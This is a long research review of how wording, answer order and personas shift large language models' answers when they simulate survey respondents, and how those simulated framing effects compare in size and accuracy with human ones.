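In human surveys, agreement bias changes answers by around 10 percent. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for it in five bare models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, using tasks about legal text rather than public opinion. For instance, a model might judge whether a contract clause is valid. The question might be phrased as a choice between "valid" and "void", as a yes/no question, or as "Do you agree" or "Do you disagree" that the clause is valid.

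Braun concluded that the models lean toward the word "no," whether it means disagreeing or agreeing. Turning the neutral English questions into yes/no questions raised the number of negative judgments by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model. When the question was "Do you disagree," answering "no" meant that the clause was valid, yet four of the five models still answered "no" more often than they had given negative judgments on the neutral question. German and Polish questions showed no clear pattern.

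Braun's own counts cast some doubt on this conclusion. Each English phrasing covered 3,394 questions. A consistent respondent who answers "no" to "Do you agree?" will answer "yes" to "Do you disagree?", so the "no" answers to the two phrasings should add up to 3,394. A lean toward "no" should raise the total. It was 3,453 for GPT-4o but 2,374 to 2,712 for the other four models, which suggests that those four leaned toward "yes." The neutral questions may have caused part of the apparent lean toward "no." Their first option was always the one that became "yes" in the yes/no version, so a model that favors first options would have chosen it too often, making its yes/no answers seem too negative by comparison.

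Huang varied both the question and the order of the options to separate the effect of an option's wording from the effect of its position. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible pull, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off had a total pull of −0.91. Of this, −0.70 was toward the word "no" and −0.21 was toward whichever option came last.

GPT-5.6-Luna's total was only −0.08, so it would have passed an ordinary test. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B and balanced their order, the model still favored the affirmative judgment by 0.42. It tended to say that it approved when asked about approving, and that it opposed when asked about opposing. Swapping words and positions can't reveal this tendency, because every yes/no question contains an affirmative judgment.

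As with agreement bias, a constant lean mostly cancels out if both wordings ask about support for the same program. It could still push answers toward a ceiling and make the framing effect look smaller.

### Reacting to any change in the text

In 2023, Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of survey questions to look for five response biases found in people, including agreement bias and a difference in responses to "forbid" and "not allow." The models mostly did not reproduce these biases, but typos, which people mostly read past, changed their answers. A shift in a model's answers after reframing is therefore weak evidence of a framing effect unless it is larger than the shift after a harmless rewording.

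Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, extended this work with 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They asked nine bare models each version of every question 25 times, for about 167,000 interviews in total. For most models, paraphrasing a question changed the answers more than replacing five of its words with synonyms. Typos with random characters changed the answers more than swapped letters, and combining a paraphrase with reversed answer options usually changed them most. All nine models favored whichever option came last. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same option about twenty times as often when that option was listed last rather than first.

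Larger models changed their answers less when the questions were altered. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often gave exactly the same spread of answers to the original and altered versions of more than half the questions, while the smallest Llama model did so for fewer than 5 percent. This measure puts small models at a disadvantage, however, because their answers also varied more when the prompt stayed the same, so two sets of 25 answers could differ by chance alone.

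The largest shift comes from a voting game in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026). In the game, 82 bare models chose between option A, which guarantees survival to anyone who picks it, and option B, which lets those who pick it survive only if enough others do too. One prompt emphasized individual survival ("If you choose option A, you will survive"), and the other emphasized that everyone would survive if more than half chose B. Each model answered each prompt 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3 percent of trials with the individual wording and 68.8 percent with the collective wording.

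The size of the shift varied by developer. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the three DeepSeek models went only from choosing it 25 percent of the time to 35 percent.

Wang and Zhang call the prompts logically equivalent, but each leaves the reader to infer something stated in the other. The individual wording omits that B voters survive if B wins, and the collective wording omits that A voters survive if A wins. This makes the pair closer to emphasis framing than to a pair like "95 percent employed" and "5 percent unemployed."

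The experiment also had no comparison rewording that shouldn't affect the answers. The models may have responded to the idea of saving everyone, to the missing guarantee for A, or to some other difference between the texts. The shift was widespread among the 82 models tested, but they all read the same two prompts, so the result may not extend to other wordings.

### What newer models have changed

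Not all newer models are steadier when the wording changes. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' multiple-choice test, changing the terms made Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite switch sides on an issue in at most 0.9 percent of pairs, but GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI released in September 2026, switched in 20.9 percent.

The same study compared Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models at equal size. The vocabulary effect in multiple choice hardly changed from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, but the gap between answers to liberal and conservative users grew from 1.11 to 1.47 points.

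Post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably, is an obvious possible cause of framing effects. Tjuatja and colleagues found that models trained on human ratings had response biases particularly unlike people's. But today's models also differ in training text, architecture and much else, so researchers would need to compare versions of one model from successive stages of training to tell which stage increases or reduces framing effects.

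Reasoning before answering can reduce some of these effects. In Huang's tests, it moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's total pull of −0.91 toward zero by 0.70. GPT-5.6-Luna's total stayed near −0.08 at every setting, but its hidden preference for the affirmative judgment fell from 0.42 to 0.22. Models don't always reason when asked to. At the low-effort setting, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning on 99 percent of calls. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues turned reasoning off for Qwen and the three closed models, so their results may not apply when those models reason.

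### Adding a persona

A persona changes the answer a model starts from, and may also change how strongly the model reacts to wording. The most relevant evidence comes from *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, which tested Hopkins and Mummolo's arguments on models answering as members of the public. It used 400 simulated respondents for each version. When personas contained only demographics, a Qwen model shifted by 0.64 standard deviations on average. Adding underlying political predispositions reduced that shift to between 0.39 and 0.48, and reduced a Gemma model's shift from 0.45 to 0.31.

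Richer personas reduced the reaction, though it was still several times the human one. The added detail may give the model something besides the argument to base its answer on. These figures compare two kinds of persona, so they don't show whether a simulated respondent reacts more or less than a model with no persona.

A single sentence describing a persona can have a much larger influence. In Bose's named framing experiment, a persona described as "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others" changed the framing effect from 0.619 to −0.319 on the disease problem and from 0.787 to −0.456 on the invented problem. With an agreeable persona, the effect was a little over 0.5 on both. Bose warns that the model may have just followed an instruction to disagree. That seems likely, since the label revealed what the experiment was about and the persona description called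 for contrary answers. Neither persona resembles a sampled member of the public, so the reversal is mainly a reason to be careful about using words like "skeptical" or "cooperative" in a persona.

Strong personas can also hide an effect. In another of Bose's experiments, a scripted character either did or didn't do the model a favor before making a burdensome request. The agreeable persona always complied and the disagreeable one almost never did, with or without the favor. Similarly, a model given the persona of a committed partisan could answer a policy question the same way however it is worded.

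*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) also combined personas with rewording. It used demographic profiles from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, and rewrote questions in more neutral language. The rewriting also changed the answer options' labels for several items, so any shift in responses to those items could come from either change.

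Wording and personas can also affect whether a model answers at all. Claude Haiku 5.5 at first declined to answer 26 percent of political questions from users described as conservative and 16 percent from those described as liberal. These descriptions applied to users, not simulated respondents, but if a simulation had the same problem, its average would shift toward liberal opinion. In Bose's experiments, gpt-oss-120B sometimes refused to divide points between two groups of people. Without a persona, naming the study raised refusals from 14 to 24 percent when the groups were based on real painters and lowered them from 19 to 10 percent when the groups were fictional. If refusals differ between a positive and a negative wording, the average of the remaining answers can shift even though no simulated respondent has changed its answer.

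## Whether simulated framing effects match human ones

Simulated answers usually shift in the same direction as human answers, but often by more. The evidence comes from a handful of studies that gave people and models the same wordings, and only three of those used personas based on real participants. Each of the three tested a different wording change: an argument about public spending, a gamble described by gains or losses, and a statement and its opposite.

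### Arguments about public spending

The closest match to a political survey is the test in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, which used Hopkins and Mummolo's four arguments. Two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, answered as 400 simulated respondents for each argument. The researchers measured how far each argument moved opinion on each of five spending issues, which gave 20 simulated shifts to compare with 20 human ones.

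The table gives the results before any statistical adjustment of the models' answers. The average shift covers the four cases in which an argument addressed the issue in question, and it was 0.10 standard deviations in people. The last two columns cover all 20 shifts, and the error is the root-mean-square difference from the human figures.

| Model | Persona | Average shift (SD) | Multiple of human shift | Correlation with human shifts | Error (SD) |
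|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Demographic | 0.64 | 6.3 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Qwen | Latent-predisposition | 0.39 | 3.8 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| Gemma | Demographic | 0.45 | 4.4 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Gemma | Latent-predisposition | 0.31 | 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

Qwen's correlation of 0.85 means that its shifts were mostly larger where people's were larger. Correlation ignores overall size, so a simulation that multiplied every human shift by six would score 1. The test is also easier than it sounds, because people tended to shift most on the issue the argument was about. A model can score fairly well just by changing its answers on that issue and leaving the others alone.

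The errors look worse. Judging by the shifts that Hopkins and Mummolo reported, a forecast that none of the arguments would change any opinion would have been off by around 0.1 standard deviations, which is less than any error in the table. So assuming no effect would probably have predicted the size of these effects better than the simulation did.

The researchers divided the simulated shifts by the human standard deviation, so the choice of units doesn't explain the overreaction. Dividing by the model's own standard deviation could have exaggerated the shifts, because that number is small when a model's personas all answer alike.

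The latent-predisposition personas were meant to fix a different problem, which is that simulated respondents follow their party too closely. In the surveys the researchers examined, party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in human ones. The new personas therefore add three things to the usual demographics: how closely the person follows politics, how much they care about each of six values such as tradition or security, and where they depart from their party. One persona, a strong Democrat, is "somewhat more conservative" on climate than most people with the same politics. The researchers drew these traits at random from a fixed distribution, without using anyone's survey answers.

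Adding sentences about each simulated respondent's political traits reduced the average shift by about 40 percent on Qwen and 30 percent on Gemma, and improved Gemma's match to the human pattern. The shifts were still three to four times too large. It's unclear why the added sentences helped. They may give each simulated respondent firmer opinions, or they may only weaken the argument's effect by making the prompt longer. The researchers checked for an effect of length in their tests of how opinions correlate by replacing the political traits with hobbies and daily routines, but they report no such check for framing.

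Correcting the level of support did not correct the reaction to wording. The researchers adjusted the simulated answers so that the group that read no argument matched the real distribution of opinion, then applied the same adjustment to the groups that read one. The average shift with latent-predisposition personas rose from 0.39 to 0.47 on Qwen and from 0.31 to 0.38 on Gemma. The shift probably grew because the models' answers were too bunched together, so stretching them to match the human spread also widened the differences between groups.

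### Gains, losses and gambles

In 2022 Joshua Kertzer and colleagues published three experiments on foreign-policy judgment. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated them with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*. Only one experiment tests gain and loss wording, using a version of the disease problem. In another, people judged whether an adversary had deliberately caused a military incident, which either did or did not kill anyone. In the remaining one, people rated the same trade proposal attributed to different authors.

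The human data cover 760 people who decided alone, 406 groups of equals and 365 groups with a leader who made the final decision. To simulate each individual, Zhu and colleagues turned a real participant's survey answers into an interview transcript and added a short summary of that person's outlook. They classified every effect as positive if its 95 percent confidence interval lay entirely above zero, negative if it lay entirely below zero, and a "non-signal" if it included zero. The simulation passed if its effect fell in the same class as the human effect.

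The GPT-4o simulation matched the human class on the gain/loss task in all three settings. The loss wording made both people and GPT-4o more willing to gamble. Among individuals, the simulation also matched on the other two tasks. Across all three tasks, it matched in four of the six group comparisons.

Human and simulated effects can fall in the same class but still differ in size. In groups with a leader, both effects on the gain/loss task were positive, but they differed significantly (p = 0.002). For the trade proposal in the same kind of group, the effects fell in different classes (negative in the simulation, a non-signal in humans) but did not differ significantly (p = 0.089). Comparing two effects therefore requires an estimate of the difference between them, with its own confidence interval.

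The perfect score for individuals is also partly due to selection, because Zhu and colleagues tried four prompts and chose as their main one the prompt that matched all three human classes. A prompt with the survey answers but no summary matched only one. Adding an instruction to reason step by step raised that to two, and the resulting prompt came closer than the main one to the size of the human gain/loss effect. With just three tasks, any of these differences could be due to chance. GPT-4o has also almost certainly seen the disease problem in training, and the study's version keeps the familiar 600 lives.

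Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the same kinds of people reacted strongly to framing in the human and simulated data. The two data sets agreed in 91 (84 percent) of 108 combinations of a task and a personal characteristic, but in all 91, neither showed a significant difference. Six significant differences appeared only in the human data and eleven only in the simulation. About five of 108 tests would be significant at the 5 percent level by chance, so the human data may have contained no real differences to find. The 84 percent agreement is therefore not evidence that GPT-4o can predict who will respond to a frame.

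Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, also used problems modeled on the disease problem, but without personas. Six models chose between a safe and a risky option in four scenarios: a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each model saw every scenario in both a gain and a loss wording. The share of safe choices was higher under the gain wording, by between 27 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 79 (Llama 4 Maverick).

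The same study surveyed 198 students at Penn State, who could open up to four cards with further details before choosing. In decisions made after opening one card or none, the gap was 19 points. This figure isn't comparable with the models' much larger gaps, because the students saw the outbreak and the fund only as gains, and the storm and the wildfire only as losses, with the gain scenarios always first. The 19 points could therefore reflect the topics or the order as well as the wording. The students who skipped the cards may also have differed from those who read them. In the original disease problem, the human gap was 50 points. Four of the six models had a larger gap than that, and two had a smaller one.

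Adding details to the prompt affected each model differently. When the models could read four cards, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, which may have pushed some models toward the safe option under both wordings. A model that matches people on a two-sentence problem could therefore differ greatly from them once a modeler adds realistic background.

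Some models may react too little to framing. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a study by Ge and colleagues that compared 20 models and included a matched human experiment. Conversational models in the study were sensitive to gain and loss wording, but reasoning models were not. If the people in that experiment showed the usual effect, the reasoning models understated it. Models often overreact in the studies described here, but most of those studies used models that answered without reasoning first.

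### Ratings of a medicine and of everyday sentences

Attribute framing, as in the employment question, has been tested much less. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) asked people and an early version of ChatGPT to rate how effective a medicine was from 1 to 7. People gave it 5.2 on average after a positive description and 4.6 after a negative one. ChatGPT gave it a 5 in all eleven positive trials and a 4 in all eleven negative ones.

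The simulated effect was therefore 1 point and the human effect was 0.6. The format alone could explain why the simulated effect was larger, because a model that gives the same whole number every time can show a shift of 0 or 1 on this scale, but never 0.6. The standard deviation of ChatGPT's ratings within each wording was zero, so the shift can't be divided by it to calculate a standardized effect size.

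Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky (2025) ran a much broader test in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*. They collected 1,000 real sentences that were clearly positive or negative, rewrote each one in a positive or negative light, and asked people and eleven models to judge the sentiment. Every model's responses correlated with people's at 0.52 or higher, with the GPT models lowest. Both people and models reacted more to positive rewriting than to negative.

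Judging the tone of a sentence is a different task from supporting or opposing a policy, and these models answered without personas. The study is still relevant to simulation because Lior and colleagues ask whether developers should want models to share the framing effect at all. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice is better off if its answer doesn't depend on wording, but a pollster simulating the public needs answers that shift with wording as people's do. A developer who removes framing effects to make a model fairer or more consistent may therefore also make it a worse simulated respondent.

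### A statement and its opposite

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) paired each of 391 British participants with a simulated counterpart. Participants rated a statement about universal basic income, penalty shootouts or weight-loss drugs, read three Reddit comments on the topic, and rated the statement again. A random half saw the statement reversed, such as that weight-loss drugs are a bad way to lose weight instead of a good one. Six models then predicted each participant's second rating, given their first rating, familiarity with the topic, demographics and personality.

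The wording affected people's first ratings on two of the three topics. Participants who saw the favorable statement about penalty shootouts or weight-loss drugs expressed more support than those who saw the unfavorable one. Framing or agreement bias could equally explain this difference.

Whether the statement was worded favorably or unfavorably had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds after reading the comments. Three of the six models did show a significant effect on at least one topic. The effect was clearest for basic income. On a scale from −2 to 2, people's average support fell by 0.43 points with the favorable statement and 0.36 with the unfavorable one. The drops were 0.54 and 0.05 for Gemini 3 Flash, and 0.50 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.6. Averaged over both wordings, support fell by about 0.30 points among Gemini's simulated respondents and about 0.40 among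 people, so comparing only these averages would not reveal how strongly the change in Gemini's answers depended on the wording.

The models moved away from the statement they saw, whereas agreement bias would have moved them toward it. Pohl and colleagues did not establish why. They also tested for framing effects in people and models separately, without testing whether the effects differed. The basic-income figures make it plausible that Gemini's effect differs from the human one, but a direct test would be stronger evidence.

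The models received each person's real first rating, so the experiment cannot show whether the models would have reproduced the wording effect on those ratings. When Pohl and colleagues had the models generate the first ratings themselves, all six got the overall distribution wrong, with too few strong opinions.

### Larger collections of experiments

Framing experiments make up a small part of the research on simulated treatment effects. In larger collections of experiments, models similarly predict the direction of effects well but their size poorly. The best-known study, led by the Harvard psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, was published in *Nature* in 2026. According to Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, it found that models such as GPT-4 can predict the results of many social-science experiments surprisingly well, but he argues for caution in using them.

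*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, covered 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 simulated the answers under each condition, and the 476 resulting effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85. Human forecasters did no better. A later version in *Nature* found that the correlation remained high for experiments that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorized results cannot fully explain it. It also found that the predictions systematically overstated the size of the effects.

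This correlation of 0.85 matches Qwen's on the spending arguments, but it comes from a much more varied set of treatments, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Some experiments have large effects and others have almost none, and a model can achieve much of this correlation by telling these apart. The effects of two versions of one slogan may differ far less than those of two experiments in the archive, so a correlation across the archive is weak evidence of whether GPT-4 would pick the better slogan.

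Predicting how an effect varies is harder still. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions (cases where one factor changes the effect of another). The larger effect of the word "welfare" on Republicans is an interaction. A simulation could get the word's average effect right and still be wrong about which party's supporters it affects more.

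### Why the shifts are too large

One likely reason is that people often ignore what they have just read. In the study by Pohl and colleagues, participants were far more likely than simulated respondents to keep their original rating. Those who changed it moved further than the simulated respondents, whose changes were small.

This can inflate an average. Suppose an argument moves one person in ten by 20 points, so average opinion shifts by 2 points. If the same argument moves six simulated respondents in ten by 10 points each, the simulated average shifts by 6. The simulated shift is three times the human one, even though the simulated respondents who moved went only half as far as the people who did. Averages alone don't show this, so a modeler should also compare how many respondents moved. That requires asking each person twice, since a split-sample experiment shows only group averages.

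Pohl and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models tend to take an action, such as updating a belief, when the prompt mentions it as an option, though they did not test this. They also cite an experiment by Rieger and Roesler in which simulated participants adjusted their estimates toward advice much more readily than people did and rarely kept their first answer.

The prompt probably contributes to the overreaction. A survey participant reads an argument after years of hearing similar ones, perhaps while distracted. A simulated respondent has only a few lines of persona and one argument, so the argument makes up much of the difference between prompts. This would explain why adding political predispositions reduced the overreaction, but it is a guess until someone varies the persona's length and content separately.

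### Larger models and richer personas

There is little direct evidence on whether larger models reproduce framing effects better. Pohl and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families generally predicted individuals' second ratings more accurately than smaller ones. The largest Gemma model had an average error of 0.69 points on the five-point scale. But size did not consistently affect whether a model's predictions were biased in one direction. The comparison also measured overall error, which can fall without any improvement in how a model reacts to wording.

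A newer and stronger model can give more stereotyped answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* tested GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier OpenAI model, on ordinary survey questions. On one survey, party explained 7.6 times as much of the variation in the model's simulated answers as in people's answers, compared with 3.2 times for Qwen and 4.3 times for Gemma. The researchers tested the framing arguments only on Qwen and Gemma, so it is not known whether GPT-6.1 Sol would also overreact to them.

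A persona's content seems to matter more than its length. When Pohl and colleagues removed demographics, personality traits or both from the personas given to three models, accuracy did not consistently fall, but a person's earlier opinion on the topic was essential. The latent-predisposition personas fit this pattern, since they helped with framing by adding political opinions and values. A modeler with a limited budget would probably gain more from asking real participants one question about the issue beforehand than from asking ten about their personality. That question would need to avoid both wordings under test, because seeing either one first could influence the result.

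Digital twins, which draw on an archive of one person's own answers, take this idea further but have not yet solved the problem. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which digital twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they were modeled on. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins with people in a series of preregistered studies and describes five systematic distortions. These results leave open whether twins reproduce the average effect of a wording change, because errors about individuals can cancel out in an average. Researchers could test this by giving twins and their human originals the same pair of wordings and comparing how each group's answers shift.

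### Whether the right direction is enough

Zhu and colleagues argue that a simulation can be useful for choosing which treatments to test on people, even if it gets the size of their effects wrong. A campaign with thirty possible messages and money to test five needs only a rough ranking. Mistakes also matter less when the true effects are small, because the worse of two nearly equal slogans works almost as well as the better one.

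Screening wordings by simulation works only if the simulation can tell effective wordings from ineffective ones. In the comparison cited by Hullman and colleagues, the false alarm rate (up to 83 percent) was about as high as the hit rate (up to 81 percent), which suggests that statistical significance in a simulation is useless for this purpose. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate wordings affect people. At those rates, the simulation would flag about 16 of the 20 and about 66 of the other 80. About a fifth of the flagged wordings would work, the same share as in a random draw. The true false alarm rate may be somewhat lower, since some of the human experiments probably missed small effects. Ranking the wordings by predicted effect size would make more sense than counting every significant result as a success.

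Inflated effect sizes are most harmful when someone has to plan a study or weigh an effect against a cost. Qwen's demographic personas showed an effect of 0.64 standard deviations, about six times the human effect of 0.10. A pollster who believed the simulated figure would interview about 40 people per wording, but detecting the human effect takes about 1,570. With only 40, the study would have roughly a 7 percent chance of detecting it, and the pollster might then conclude that the wording doesn't matter.

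Dividing every simulated effect by the same number would not correct the overstatement, because its size varies. On the spending arguments, it ranged from 3.1 to 7.2 times depending on the model, the persona and the adjustments to the answers. Rescaling also leaves errors in the pattern of effects uncorrected. The shifts from Gemma's demographic personas had a correlation of 0.59 with the human shifts, so even the best rescaling would account for only about 35 percent of the variation in the human shifts.

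A better approach is to combine the simulation with some human answers. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, consider simulated answers unreliable as a replacement for people but show that they can make estimates from human data more precise. In the version that Zhu and colleagues tested, the combined estimate is:

combined effect = H + λ(S_all − S_sample)

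H is the effect measured among the people surveyed. S_all is the simulated effect for everyone in the population of interest, and S_sample is the simulated effect for the surveyed people only. The difference between S_all and S_sample corrects for an unrepresentative sample, if the simulation is right about how the two groups differ. λ sets the weight of the correction, from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction).

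Overstated effects do less harm here, because a constant error appears in both S_all and S_sample and cancels out. But in Zhu and colleagues' data, the best weight estimated from the data was about 0.11 or 0.12, and using it lowered the average error across their three tasks by less than 0.001 compared with using the human answers alone. When they deliberately drew unrepresentative human samples and applied the correction in full, it brought the estimate closer to the truth in only 41 percent of draws. A random tenth of the human answers, with no simulation, had an average error of 0.151, compared with 0.224 for the uncorrected simulation.

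## Whether a simulation is more accurate under one frame

A simulation that overreacts to wording must be wrong about average support under at least one of the two wordings, but it could be equally wrong under both. Few researchers have compared accuracy between wordings. Researchers who gave people and models the same wordings mostly measured how far answers shifted, and paid less attention to how close the simulated answers came to people's under each wording. Most of what we know about accuracy therefore comes from arithmetic and experiments on other treatments.

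### Ways to measure accuracy

The simplest measure is the error in average support. Pew Research Center (2023) illustrates it with Donald Trump's share of the 2020 vote, which was 47 percent. A survey estimate of 42 percent has a signed error of −5 points, and an estimate of 49 percent has a signed error of +2. The absolute error ignores direction, so errors of −5 and +5 both count as 5. The mean absolute error is the average of the absolute errors over several questions.

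An average can also be right when the answers behind it are wrong. If half of a sample strongly supports a policy and half strongly opposes it, a simulation in which everyone is neutral gets the average right. A distance between distributions detects this error because it compares the share of respondents who chose each option. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they diverge. It ignores the order of the options, so mistaking strong support for mild support counts the same as mistaking it for strong opposition. The earth mover's distance measures how far answers would have to move along the scale for the two distributions to match. Both measures ignore who gave which answer, so a simulation that swapped the answers of equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans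 could still get a perfect score.

The share of matching answers compares each simulated respondent with the real person behind the persona, but it also depends on how divided people are. Suppose 60 percent of people support a program under the positive wording and 50 percent under the negative one. A simulation that always answers "support" matches 60 percent of people under the positive wording and 50 percent under the negative one. It appears 10 points more accurate under the positive wording, although it doesn't use the personas under either.

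Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, correct for this with the proportionate reduction in error:

PRE = (E₁ − E₂) / E₁

E₁ is the number of errors from always guessing the majority's answer, and E₂ is the number of errors the simulation makes. The simulation that always answers "support" scores 0 under both wordings. One that matched 70 percent of people under the positive wording and 62.5 percent under the negative would score 0.25 under both, because each time it makes a quarter fewer errors than guessing the majority's answer. When almost everyone agrees, E₁ is small, so a few errors can change the score a lot.

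People also don't always repeat their own answers. Shor and colleagues describe a study that allowed for this by dividing a model's accuracy by how consistently participants repeated their answers two weeks later. If people answer a confusing wording less consistently, even a very good simulation will match fewer of their answers.

### How accurate simulations are now

In a September 2026 test using digital twins, the Pew Research Center found that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood badly. Smith (2026) reports in *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* that the twins were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. Smith also reports in *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups.

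The survey firm Verasight, which has an interest in the result because it sells surveys of real people, found a similar pattern. Its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* says that its first simulations came within 4 points of the human figures on frequently asked political questions, but the error within subgroups averaged 10 points and could reach 30 for the smallest. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes one test in which Trump's overall approval was off by only about 4 points, even though the model labeled about 20 percent of the people who disapproved of him as approving. With digital twins, the firm came within about 2 points on Trump approval but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer questions. The larger error on newer questions matters for anyone testing two wordings of a new policy.

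In an unfinished draft, Shor and colleagues compared many models' answers to 30 policy questions from 2021 with those of more than 17,000 Americans. The best model, Claude 3 Haiku, matched 72 percent of individual answers, for a PRE of 0.35. Gemini 3 Flash had one of the smallest median errors in overall support, at 6.7 points, but its median error was 20 points among Democrats and 33 among Republicans. Its errors for the two parties must have largely canceled out in the overall figures.

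If a model overstates how much one party reacts to a wording and understates how much the other does, these errors can cancel out. Its overall error may then be the same under both wordings, even if its accuracy for each party differs between them. A modeler should therefore calculate accuracy for each party as well as for the whole sample.

A few large errors can also distort the comparison. GPT-5 mini's median error was 9.7 points, but its mean was 14.0 because it missed badly on some questions, once by 61 points. In a study of twelve policies, a miss of that size under only one wording would raise that wording's average error by about 5 points.

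### Signed and absolute errors

Let S₊ and S₋ be average simulated support under the positive and negative wordings, and H₊ and H₋ the human averages. The signed error under the positive wording is S₊ − H₊, and under the negative wording it is S₋ − H₋. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives:

(S₊ − H₊) − (S₋ − H₋) = (S₊ − S₋) − (H₊ − H₋)

The right-hand side is the simulated framing effect minus the human one. Testing whether the signed error differs between frames is therefore the same as testing whether the simulated and human framing effects differ, which is question 2. A researcher who has already compared the two effects learns nothing new from this test.

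Absolute errors, however, can be equal under both wordings even when a simulation gets the framing effect wrong. In the first section's invented examples, simulation A doubles the human framing effect and simulation B erases it, but both miss by 5 points under each wording.

| | Support, positive wording (%) | Support, negative wording (%) | Signed error, positive | Signed error, negative | Difference in signed errors | Difference in absolute errors |
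|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 50 | | | | |
| Simulation A | 65 | 45 | +5 | −5 | +10 | 0 |
| Simulation B | 55 | 55 | −5 | +5 | −10 | 0 |

The signed errors show what the absolute errors hide: A's framing effect is 10 points too large and B's is 10 points too small.

How much of a mistaken framing effect shows up in the absolute errors depends on the simulation's overall level. Let L be the average of the two signed errors, which is how far the simulation is too favorable overall, and let D be the error in its framing effect. The signed errors are then L + D/2 and L − D/2, and it follows that:

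gap between the absolute errors = the smaller of 2|L| and |D|

If a simulation is 8 points too favorable overall and overstates the framing effect by 4, it misses by 10 points under the positive wording and 6 under the negative, a gap of 4. If it is only 1 point too favorable overall but overstates the framing effect by 10, its errors are +6 and −4, which differ in size by 2. The second simulation estimates the framing effect much less accurately, yet its accuracy differs less between frames. When L is zero, as in simulations A and B, the gap is zero however wrong the simulated framing effect is.

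The direction of the gap also depends on L and D. A simulation that overreacts to wording will be less accurate under the positive wording if it overstates support for the policy overall, and less accurate under the negative wording if it understates support. Since most audits find that models lean liberal, and most tests find that they overreact to wording, we might expect larger errors under the positive wording of a liberal policy and under the negative wording of a conservative one. This is only a guess, because personas could weaken or reverse the liberal lean. But if it's right, a study that mixed liberal and conservative policies could find no average difference in accuracy between the wordings, even if there was a difference for every policy.

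All of this applies to errors in averages, but not to the share of matching answers or to errors calculated person by person, because misses in opposite directions don't cancel out in those measures.

### Scoring both wordings against one survey

A pollster normally asks only one version of a question, so a modeler will often have human answers to one wording and simulated answers to two. It is tempting to score both sets of simulated answers against the same survey. If the survey used the positive wording, the error calculated for the negative wording is:

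S₋ − H₊ = (S₋ − H₋) − (H₊ − H₋)

If a simulation's answers to the negative wording are scored against people's answers to the positive wording, the measured error is the true error minus the human framing effect. For the policy in the table, a perfect simulation would give 60 percent under the positive wording and 50 percent under the negative. Scored against the positive wording alone, it would have errors of 0 and −10 points, and would seem to fail under the negative wording. A simulation that ignored the wording and gave 60 percent both times would seem perfect. Adding more personas doesn't help, because the missing information is how people would answer the negative wording.

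*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* tested whether changing the prompt could stop models from giving socially approved answers more often than people do. Three models each answered ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies as 5,441 simulated respondents. Besides the original wording, the study tried a more neutral version in the third person ("How would this respondent assess..."), a version with the meaning reversed, and two added instructions, one encouraging analytical reasoning and the other sincerity. It scored the models' answers to every version against people's answers to the original questions.

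The neutral version brought two of the three models closer to the human answers. Reversing the meaning gave mixed results, and the added instructions showed no systematic benefit. Comparing each version's results with the human answers is a reasonable way to find a prompt that predicts answers to the original survey. But it can't show that models simulate neutral questions more accurately than loaded ones, because the people in the survey never read the neutral versions. They might well have answered those differently, since the study cites evidence that people give fewer socially approved answers to neutral and third-person questions.

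When the researchers treated each question as one observation, most of the average effects did not generalize beyond the ten questions. The clearest exception was third-person phrasing on its own, which reliably brought Llama 3.1 8B closer to the human answers and reduced GPT-4.1-mini's excess of socially approved answers.

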